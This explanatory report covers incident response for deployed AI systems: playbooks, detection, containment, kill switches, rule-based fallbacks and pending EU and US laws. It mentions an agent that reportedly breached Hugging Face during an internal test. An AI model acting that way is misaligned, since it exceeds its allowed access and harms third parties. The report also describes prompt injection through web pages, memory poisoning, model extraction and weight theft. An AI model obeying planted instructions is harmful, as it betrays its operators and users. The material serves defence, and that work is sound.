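# Incident response for AI systems: disconnecting a compromised model and falling back to fixed rules

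## What is an incident response playbook for an AI system?

An incident response playbook is a written and rehearsed set of steps for handling one type of security incident. It lists who does what, in which order and on whose authority. Organisations have kept playbooks for ransomware and stolen passwords for years. A playbook for an AI system covers cases where a model already in use leaks data, is copied by an outsider, or is manipulated into acting against its operator's intent. The most urgent part is containment, which means stopping further harm before the cause is fully known or removed. For a model, containment can go as far as cutting it off from its users, its tools and its data.

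Requests keep arriving after a model is disconnected. A bank without its fraud-scoring model must still approve or refuse card payments, and customers still write to a shop whose chatbot is offline. One option is a rule-based fallback, fixed logic that people wrote in advance and that takes over the model's task while it is offline. The bank's fallback might hold every large payment from a device the customer has not used before. This rule is cruder than a learned score, but staff can read it and know what it will do.

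These playbooks apply to different kinds of model. Predictive models turn an input into a score or a category, as in fraud detection. Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. Agents are language models with tools that let them search a database, send an email or make a payment.

### The plan, the playbook and the response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident, in essence, as something that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks security policy. It is the third revision of SP 800-61, the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and much of the guidance on AI incidents builds on it.

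An organisation's incident response plan and the policy behind it apply to every incident. They assign roles, rank incidents by severity and establish who has the authority to disconnect or shut down a system. A playbook lists the tasks for one type of incident. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write detailed procedures for every possible situation, and suggest covering the most common types. An operator of AI systems would therefore have one plan and several playbooks, since the steps for dealing with a stolen model file hardly help against a poisoned document.

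Incident response is a cycle of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and improving. NIST divides preparation into Govern, Identify and Protect, calls the next three stages Detect, Respond and Recover, and draws improvements from all six. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, lists tasks for AI systems at each stage. Before an incident, staff list the models in production with their owners, data and risks, track versions of prompts and settings, and store secure backups. They detect trouble by watching logs for signs such as unusual volumes of queries. They respond by limiting the damage, removing the cause and telling the people affected. To recover, they restore the model from a trusted copy or retrain it, and test it before it takes full traffic again. They use what they learn at each stage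 to add controls and improve playbooks.

NIST used to draw the incident response cycle as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. CoSAI still arranges its workflow that way. Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle because it suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. A rule-based fallback may therefore have to run for so long that rules adequate for an afternoon are no longer good enough.

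### Leaks, copies and manipulation

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data or of the model itself. In the simplest case, an intruder steals the model's files, for example by exploiting a software flaw to gain administrator access to a server and downloading them. The valuable part is the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere. Disconnecting the original model from its users does not stop the intruder from running the copy.

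In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers, without touching the original model's files. A rival could use this method to build an imitation of a company's chatbot. Each answer adds to the loss, so refusing the attacker's queries stops further loss.

A model or its tools can also leak private data even if nobody steals the model itself. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who reconstructs people's medical histories from a model's outputs. An agent may leak data more directly, by looking up a customer's file and emailing it to the wrong person. Disconnecting the model prevents further leaks but cannot recover data that has already leaked.

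Existing lists of incident types classify model theft and copying differently. CoSAI puts stolen weights and imitation by reverse engineering under one entry. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, counts model theft as an attack on an AI system but classifies one form of copying, training an uncensored version of a model on its answers, as misuse. A playbook author probably does better to ask what the attacker took and how than to rely on the label.

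One form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. For example, an attacker might add a line to a web page telling any AI assistant to disclose restricted information. An assistant that reads the page may follow the instruction because it receives the operator's instructions and the page's text in the same form. CoSAI calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include commands that an attacker types in directly.

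Poisoning changes the data a model learns from or looks up. In CoSAI's example, an attacker adds fake reviews to training data so that the model favours certain products. An attacker may also poison an agent's memory, the notes it stores from earlier sessions and rereads later. A poisoned memory or training set keeps doing harm until someone finds and cleans it, whereas an injected instruction may do harm in only one conversation.

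A predictive model that doesn't follow written instructions can still be fooled by crafted inputs. A piece of tape on a speed-limit sign can make a driving system misread the number. Similarly, a fraudster could vary the size and timing of payments until a bank's scoring model lets them through.

### How this differs from an ordinary breach

Investigators of an ordinary breach look for a stolen password, malicious software or a login from an unusual location. An attacker who manipulates a chatbot may have done nothing except send text through the same interface customers use. The evidence then consists of the conversation and whatever the model did in response, which often nobody has recorded. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop talk, James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged,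 and architecturally complex" and argued that traditional methods were not designed for it.

Investigators cannot rely on rerunning an attack to see what a language model produced, because the model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). CoSAI therefore advises operators to keep the raw outputs as well as the prompts, the settings and a log of every tool the model used. The problem is smaller for a typical fraud-scoring model, which returns the same score for the same input as long as nobody has changed the model.

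The oddest difference is that the component causing the harm may be working as built. Developers train language models to follow instructions in text, and a model that follows an instruction planted in a document is doing what it was trained to do. It has not crashed, its files are intact, and there may be no faulty code to repair. Restoring a clean copy, a standard remedy after a breach, brings back a model that would follow the same instruction again.

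The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, connects these difficulties to a risk of overreaction. The institute rates an AI system on observability, which is how far its operator can see what it is doing and why, and on controllability, which is how far the operator can limit the effects. Staff who can stop a system but cannot see the cause of a problem tend to take excessive measures, up to suspending everything. The institute also warns that fixed countermeasures may cause too much downtime because AI systems update themselves while running. That reason seems overstated for the many models whose weights stay the same between releases, though their memories, documents and tools may change daily. The warning still applies directly to disconnecting a model and switching to rules, since that is a fixed countermeasure.

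### What the playbook contains

CoSAI gives every playbook the same six fields. The right-hand column below fills them in for an invented case, a shop's chatbot that has begun to reveal other customers' orders.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident type | A clear description of the incident | Customer data leaves through the chatbot's answers |
| Detection | The alerts and reporting channels that would reveal it | A filter flags order numbers that do not belong to the user; a customer complains |
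| Triage and severity | Criteria for how serious it is, and whom to notify | Number of customers and kind of data; the privacy lawyer hears at once |
| Containment steps | A checklist of immediate actions | Cut the chatbot's access to orders; show a fixed menu instead |
| Eradication and recovery | Technical steps to fix the problem and restore the system | Correct the database permissions, retest, reopen in stages |
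| Communication plan | Message templates approved in advance | A notice to the customers affected |

The coalition also supplies sample playbooks modelled on CACAO, an OASIS standard for writing playbooks that software can carry out in part. Its sample for prompt injection begins by scanning user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's own configuration for known attack patterns. If a user typed the attack, the software suspends the session and a person reviews the history. If it came from a web page, stricter checks apply to the retrieved text, or the software removes it. If it is in the agent's configuration, the agent goes offline. Every branch ends with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident log.

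The sample shows how a playbook can limit what is disconnected according to the attack, so that one hostile user does not cause everyone to lose the service. It is only a sketch, though. Its scan for known patterns will miss new ones, and a team would have to adapt it before any software could run it, because it uses a "decision" step that is absent from CoSAI's own list of CACAO step types. It also has no step for what users receive once the agent is offline. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI mentions activating alternative systems and standardising "fallback modes", but none of the six fields is reserved for a fallback. An operator who wants fixed rules to take over has to add that, most naturally among the containment steps.

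Those steps use some engineering terms with fairly exact meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Endpoint | The network address at which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers (elsewhere in security, a laptop or server) |
| Gateway | The software that stands between callers and models and decides where each request goes |
| Kill switch | A prepared control that stops a model or cuts its connections at once |
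| Circuit breaker | Software that stops sending requests to a component after set failure conditions, and later tests whether it has recovered |
| Rollback | Replacing the running version of a model or its configuration with an earlier one |
| Known-good version | A stored version of a model, its data and its settings that staff have checked and believe to be untampered |
| Fail open, fail closed | When a check stops working, to let everything through (open) or to block everything (closed) |

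### How the guidance developed

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's general incident response guidance to a 1991 publication, which SP 800-61 followed in 2004. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to apply this approach to AI. It addresses developers of the most capable models and focuses on catastrophic risks. Its measures range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, and include limits on how often people can use the model, which features it offers and what they can use it for. It also recommends that developers define fallback options for customers before any interruption. In one scenario, a developer cuts the hourly prompt allowance for everyone except safety-critical customers on a list drawn up beforehand, and contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to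 discuss other systems.

O'Brien and colleagues left out openly published models because a developer cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download. This limit matters less for operators, since a company that runs an open model on its own servers can still disconnect its own copy.

CoSAI's framework, dated 27 October 2025 (its approval line misprints the year as 2026), shifted the focus from catastrophe to everyday security work. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its book in January 2026 as an extension of NIST's guide. Comments closed the same month on NIST's preliminary draft on how organisations might secure their AI systems and defend against attacks that use AI.

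In its AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, covering stolen, leaking and manipulated models. The other would produce recommendations for harm from misuse or malfunction, which may not involve an intruder. It was still an open question whether new text was needed. In slides for the same day, Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify it.

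Two publications have come out since. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public reporting. (The NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and for civilian cybersecurity.) The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. They are of limited help with a manipulated model, because they cover only actions that nobody instructed, and the agencies count an injected prompt as an instruction. The workshop report followed on 2 November, announced in NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, had by then replaced "AI" in the title. The bulletin still describes updating SP 800-61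 as future work.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the ten most important areas. Take-up looks slow. In *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity, wrote that not many organisations had updated their playbooks for AI incidents, but gave no figures.

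## What triggers containment, and who may order it?

Containment usually starts with limited evidence, such as a customer's complaint about an odd answer, a supplier's report of a stolen access key, or a monitoring alert that some count has left its normal range. Microsoft's security blog advises teams to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. Teams can stop the harm only if their records indicate the kind of attack under way, since blocking an account may slow copying but does nothing about a poisoned document. They also need to know in advance who may order containment.

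### Which records reveal which attack

CoSAI pairs the records an operator can keep with the threats they help expose. The table below builds on those pairings and adds, for each one, an innocent event that would produce the same warning sign.

| Attack | Records to check | Warning sign | Innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model extraction | Number, timing and content of queries; payment details | Many accounts send near-identical requests about one skill | A company runs a large batch of similar tasks |
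| Theft of the model's files | File access, outgoing traffic | Someone copies the weights when no release is due | A backup |
| Data theft through an agent | Tool calls, outgoing traffic | One lookup returns thousands of customers | A monthly report |
| Prompt injection | Retrieved documents and the tool calls that follow | The agent reads a web page, then does something the user never requested | The agent interprets a vague request generously |
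| Poisoned memory | Writes to memory, with their origin | Text from an outside page becomes a standing instruction | A user asks the assistant to remember a preference |
| Fooling a predictive model | Scores, and later the true outcomes | High scores become rarer while losses rise | Holiday shopping changes how people spend |

An agent that leaks data does so through tools it has permission to use, so a log entry reading "database lookup, succeeded" is nearly useless. The log has to include what the agent asked for and how much data it received. Monitoring outgoing traffic provides a second check, which works best for large files. The weights of a big language model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and take a noticeable time to copy. A bank's fraud-scoring model may be only a few megabytes, and its theft would go unnoticed in ordinary traffic, so the list of who opened the file is the better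 record.

Prompt injection is hard to see in any single record, because a hidden instruction in a web page is harmless if the model ignores it, and the user may have wanted the email an agent sent. Investigators have to look at the order of events, so they need a session identifier that links the retrieved text to the actions that followed. CoSAI includes one in its list of fields to log. Memory needs its own log because weeks may pass between the poisoned entry and the harm. If every entry is stored with its origin, staff can trace the sessions that reread a poisoned entry and delete it without wiping the rest.

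A fraud-scoring model has no conversations to read, so its operator watches the scores. Banks often compare today's scores with those of a reference period using the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of payments that fell into score band i during the reference period, and aᵢ is the share today. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. Suppose 90% of payments normally score low, 8% medium and 2% high. Fraudsters then learn to evade the model, and the shares become 90.5%, 8.5% and 1%. The share of high scores has halved, but the index is only about 0.007. A bank watching only the index would miss the change, but an alarm on the high band would go off. Even then, the bank would not know whether fraud had fallen or the model had stopped detecting it until cardholders disputed their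 payments, often weeks later.

Many organisations do not yet collect such signals, and Microsoft warns that they may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. It also notes that AI systems often log little and delete it early, which protects users' privacy but leaves investigators without a record of what a user saw or which data the model accessed. Operators have to settle this trade-off before an incident, because they cannot later recover what the system never logged.

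### Copying across 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes large-scale model extraction. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using it on Claude, its language model, in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

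That comes to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use, so a cap on queries per account might have missed much of the traffic. The accounts stood out because they resembled each other. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Prompts that looked harmless individually arrived in tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Resellers of access made the pattern harder to see. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

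Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning accounts had limited effect because new ones replaced them. The responses Anthropic lists are better detection, stricter checks on the types of account that the laboratories had exploited most, sharing technical indicators with other companies, and work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training a copy. The list does not include disconnecting Claude, which would have cut off every legitimate customer to stop traffic that narrower measures could at least slow.

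Fortune (2026) reported the figures as an allegation, and caution about the attribution is warranted. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, industry partners' observations, but its account does not include the underlying records. It also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. An operator could block the accounts before establishing who was behind them, because the coordinated pattern was reason enough.

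### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even a good detector is unreliable on any single alert. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Sessions | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 |

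Only 90 of about 1,090 alerts are real, or roughly 8%, and ten hostile sessions go undetected. If a person needs five minutes to check an alert, checking a day's alerts takes about 90 hours, or more than eleven working days. If any alert could disconnect the model, it would be disconnected every 80 seconds on average.

The general formula is

P(real | alert) = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of sessions that are hostile, d the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Because h is so small here, catching more attacks hardly improves the odds. With d at 100%, the figure would rise only to 9%. To make half the alerts real, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.009%, about an eleventh of what it was.

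An 8% chance that an alert is real is enough to justify some steps but not others. Suppose a step causes disruption D whether or not the attack is real, and prevents harm H if it is. With a probability p that the alert is real, the step is worth taking when p × H is greater than D. At 8%, the harm has to be more than 12.5 times as great as the disruption. Suspending one session interrupts one customer for a few minutes, so software can do it without asking anyone. Software can also take other narrow steps that staff can easily undo, such as slowing down an account or holding an email for review. Full disconnection takes the service away from everybody, which can be very disruptive even if the alarm is false, so it needs either better evidence or a very severe potential harm. An 8% chance may justify disconnecting an agent that can change medication doses, but would not justify disconnecting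 one that recommends films.

Better evidence usually means a second signal of a different kind. Suppose a check on outgoing traffic also catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, both will flag 81 hostile sessions and about 10 harmless ones, so 89% of the double alerts are real. Requiring both alerts raises the number of missed attacks from 10 to 19, so a single alert should still trigger the narrow steps. But the mistakes may not be independent. For example, a teacher who pastes sample attacks into the chatbot for a security class could set off two text filters at once, and the second would add almost no evidence. Pairing a text filter with a record of the agent's actions makes a shared mistake less likely.

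The daily number of alerts is also evidence. If false alarms were independent of each other, the total would normally stay within about 100 of 1,090, and a day with 1,500 would need an explanation. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, for instance when a product launch changes what thousands of customers ask about, so an operator has to learn the normal range from its own history. An alert is also much more likely to be true during a large attack. With 10,000 hostile sessions instead of 100, the same detector would produce 9,000 true alerts and about 990 false ones.

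### Severity levels

Severity levels turn this reasoning into instructions that a tired person can follow. CoSAI recommends ranking incidents by their seriousness, how far the damage could spread, what regulators might require and the harm to customers or patients. Microsoft cautions that such criteria can guide judgement but not replace it. In its example, a model giving inaccurate medical information differs in severity from the same model getting a trivia question wrong. A company with several AI systems therefore probably needs separate examples for each, even if the levels have the same names.

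Here is an invented scale for a shop's assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds:

| Level | Situation | Evidence needed | Step | Who may order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One user tries to see another customer's order | One alert | Suspend the session | Software, automatically |
| 2 | The trick has worked on one customer's data | One alert that a person has checked | Switch off order lookups | Engineer on duty |
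| 3 | Data from many customers may be leaking by an unknown route | Two independent signals | Disconnect the model and start the fixed rules | Incident commander |
| 4 | The assistant may be sending large refunds to strangers | One credible signal | Disconnect the model and its payment access | Incident commander, or the engineer on duty if the commander does not answer within five minutes |

The levels reflect how much damage an incident could do, since nobody knows at the start of a leak how many records have leaked. A team that waits for the count before moving up a level gives the leak time to grow. Level 4 requires less evidence than level 3 because the shop could lose far more money in an hour of fraudulent refunds than in an hour without its assistant. A shop with a low cap on refunds might reasonably put the same event at level 2.

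### Who gives the order

CoSAI's framework includes a table that lists who is accountable for each task, who carries it out, who is consulted and who is informed. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline. The AI or machine-learning engineer does this after legal and compliance staff are consulted, and the communications team is informed. Legal staff are accountable for external statements, and the commander is only consulted.

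According to Microsoft, the commander's job is to bring together what the specialists know, and everyone must understand who has the authority to decide. The commander does not have to be the best engineer. It is better to keep the containment decision away from the product's owner, because a manager whose sales depend on the chatbot has an incentive to wait for more evidence. An engineer without clear authority may also hesitate, for fear of being blamed for an unnecessary outage.

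Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in support of a bill on shutting down the most powerful AI systems that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Ordinary companies also need to settle procedure in advance. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, but finding the vice-president who can order containment could take most of that time, and an agent can send hundreds of emails while people search.

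CoSAI's table lists one commander and one legal contact, and leaves open what happens when neither answers the phone at night or on a weekend. An operator can name deputies and get the legal advice in advance, as a written list of situations in which staff may disconnect the model before calling the lawyers. It can also give the engineer on duty a temporary power, for example to disconnect the model for one hour, after which the commander must confirm or reverse the decision. These measures work only if the engineer's account has permission to operate the switch, so it makes sense that CoSAI lists emergency access procedures among the things to prepare.

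Microsoft also wants staff to feel safe raising an alarm, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. That reasoning holds for waking a manager, but less so for disconnecting a model that a million people use. A playbook should therefore let everybody raise an alarm but authorize only a few people to disconnect the model.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

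Many operators rent a model from a supplier and reach it over the internet. They can stop sending requests to it but cannot control the supplier's servers. CoSAI therefore makes suppliers responsible for securing the infrastructure that runs the model and building in standard safeguards, while the companies that use the model are responsible for its instructions, filtering in their own applications and detecting incidents.

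Because of this division, the company that has the evidence may not be the one that can disconnect the model. A bank may notice that its assistant is sending strange emails without knowing that the same malicious web page has affected fifty of its supplier's other customers. The supplier may see a pattern across thousands of accounts, as Anthropic did, while each customer sees only its own normal-looking traffic. Either company may have to ask the other to act, possibly at night and across time zones.

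The contract with the supplier should settle this. It can name a contact who answers at any hour, set deadlines for the supplier to suspend a compromised account or hand over logs, and require notice when the supplier itself takes the model down. Some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch into their AI contracts, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interview with a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith. The lawyer explained that they do so because technology moves much faster than legislation.

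### What EU law will require

Several duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, require the ability to stop an AI system. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A shop's chatbot would not normally be considered high-risk. A bank's fraud-scoring model would not be either, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

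Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define that state, and switching the system off may not achieve it. If a hospital's triage system stops mid-shift, staff still need to put patients in some order, and a set of fixed rules is one way to do so.

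Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a rule-based fallback is one permitted method but is not required. The next paragraph of the article is more relevant to a security playbook because it calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs crafted to fool a model.

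Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26(5), deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, must monitor it. If they have reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. "Reason to consider" is a lower bar than proof, though one alert with an 8% chance of being real seems very unlikely to meet it. The authorities and courts have yet to decide where the threshold lies. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which in effect makes it a legal duty to settle the decision beforehand.

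None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, told its members. Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the date for full effect. As of December 2026, an EU operator that gives its staff the power to stop a high-risk system is therefore preparing for these duties before they apply, although data protection and financial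 rules may already require it to act.

### The US kill-switch bills

In the United States, members of Congress introduced several bills on stopping AI systems between July and September 2026. None has become law.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order proportionate action, up to a shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order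 in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not reply within five days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

Lieu describes the approach as restricting first and shutting down only as a last resort. The bill accordingly directs the department to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This last measure is the closest thing to a fallback in the bill, and the department would have to consider it but not require it. The department would also have to weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

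Most incidents that concern an ordinary operator would fall outside the bill. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The lawyer TechTarget interviewed thought this should calm fears that the law would reach "the everyday deployer". The bill's list of incidents omits both theft of the weights by an outsider and extraction through queries. It includes a covered model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could arguably cover any agent that obeys a planted instruction, however small the harm.

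Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a further gap. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. Two days before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

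Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September. According to a release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), NIST would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network, checking who built it, monitoring it for prompt injection and data theft, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. This might be the most useful of the bills for someone writing a playbook, because it covers the agents a company runs and not only the laboratories that train the models.

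The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Its Senate sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, wants developers, not the government, to decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul worried that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, including tools that analyse prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September (McEachran, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

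Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill answers the first two questions fairly well because it names the officials and lists the actions. It is less clear about when those actions would be justified, because so much could count as an unintended goal.

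McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown of the AI tools they rely on. Under Lieu's bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to tell its users about the order and its likely effect on them, but only "to the extent practicable", and the bill does not guarantee them notice before the model stops. A bank that uses the model for customer service could have to switch to its fallback because of an incident elsewhere.

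## How is a model disconnected, and what does that leave running?

An order to contain a model can mean blocking one customer's account or shutting down every server that runs it. Staff usually have several options in between, and each leaves something active, such as the attacker's other accounts or a job the model had already started.

### From one account to the whole system

The Coalition for Secure AI lists disabling tools, returning to an earlier model, limiting query rates, blocking malicious inputs, isolating systems and revoking leaked keys. It also lists temporary precautions such as stricter filters and human approval. The table below arranges such measures from narrow to wide for a shop's assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds.

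| Measure | What it stops | What still runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block an account | Requests from one user | The attacker's other accounts |
| Limit query rates | Fast copying and bulk lookups | Slow copying |
| Disable one tool | New refunds, for example | Order lookups, and refunds already in a queue |
| Quarantine a data source | Answers based on a suspect document | Instructions that the assistant has already copied into its memory |
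| Make the model read-only | Changes to orders, payments and memory | Lookups, and leaks through answers |
| Roll back | Harm from a tampered model, prompt or setting | Attacks that also work on the earlier version |
| Close the endpoint | New requests to the model | Jobs and scripts already under way |
| Isolate the whole system | All traffic in and out | Work that outside services have already accepted |

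A rate limit slows an attack but rarely ends it. An attacker with 1,000 accounts who wants a million answers needs ten days at a limit of 100 queries per account per day. Lowering the limit to 20 raises this to 50 days, but the attacker can get back to ten by opening 4,000 more accounts.

An agent in read-only mode can still leak company data if it can open web pages. Each request transmits the page's address, and a hidden instruction can make the agent put a customer's details in that address. Read-only mode therefore also has to restrict which sites the agent can contact.

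Rollback may have to cover more than the weights. If an attacker has altered the system prompt, the list of permitted tools or the search index, restoring only the weights won't undo those changes.

At least one law lets the provider decide how much to shut down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI services, which require a provider facing a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep records. App stores have a separate duty to suspend or delist such services.

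### Matching the measure to the attack

The operator can respond to model extraction by blocking accounts and slowing suspicious traffic. Blocking linked accounts all at once is better than blocking them one by one, which gives the attacker time to work out which shared feature led to their detection.

When an agent is leaking data, staff can disable either the tool that reads the data or the route by which it leaves. If the data leaves by email, disabling email protects every database the agent can read. If it leaves in the agent's answers, the only option short of shutting down the agent is to disable the tool that reads the data.

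For a prompt injection, staff remove the document that contains it and suspend the sessions in which the agent read it. Whoever planted that document may have planted others, so it makes sense to keep the agent read-only until someone has searched for them. If the agent's memory is poisoned, staff can turn the memory off, and the assistant otherwise still works. If they close the endpoint without cleaning the memory, the harm resumes when the model is back.

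While an intruder is copying a model's files, staff should block outgoing connections from the server and disable the account the intruder is using. Once the copy is complete, it is too late to prevent the theft by disconnecting the original, but the theft can still be a reason to replace it. For example, a fraudster who has a bank's scoring model can try millions of invented payments on the copy, unobserved, until some of them score low. The fraudster then knows how to get past the bank's own model, even though nobody has tampered with it.

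How fast a measure works matters as much as how wide it is. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineering blog post, argues that for each feature, containment has to take less time than the harm does. That can be milliseconds for a tool whose actions nobody can undo, or hours for one that only gives advice. The harm done before a cut takes effect is roughly

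harm = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the harm per second, t₁ the time to notice, t₂ the time to decide and t₃ the time for the cut to reach every server. Suppose the shop's assistant sends a stranger $50 every two seconds. Staff notice after five minutes, take five more to decide, and the switch needs one minute to take effect. By then the shop has sent 330 refunds, or $16,500. An instant switch would have saved only 30 of them. In this example the shop would gain far more from a spending limit that blocks refunds automatically.

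### Closing an endpoint, step by step

Suppose the incident commander orders a full disconnection at 14:00. The engineer on duty first cuts the assistant's access to payments, because money is leaving through it, and then cuts the rest of its access.

Collecting evidence before shutting down a model can delay the shutdown. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices in October 2026, listing evidence collection fifth and shutting down undesired activity sixth. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), an industry news report, joins the two steps with "then". That order may suit a laboratory watching an agent in a closed test, but a shop losing $25 a second should follow Microsoft's advice to stop the harm first.

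Staff can often stop a model without losing evidence by pausing its program instead of ending it. Ending the program erases the text the model was working on, tool results that no log has recorded yet, open network connections and temporary credentials. A paused program does nothing further but keeps all of this in the computer's memory, where staff can copy it later. The weights are stored on disk, so checking them is less urgent. To see whether anyone has altered them, staff only need to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of the known-good version. They should also turn off the automatic deletion of logs.

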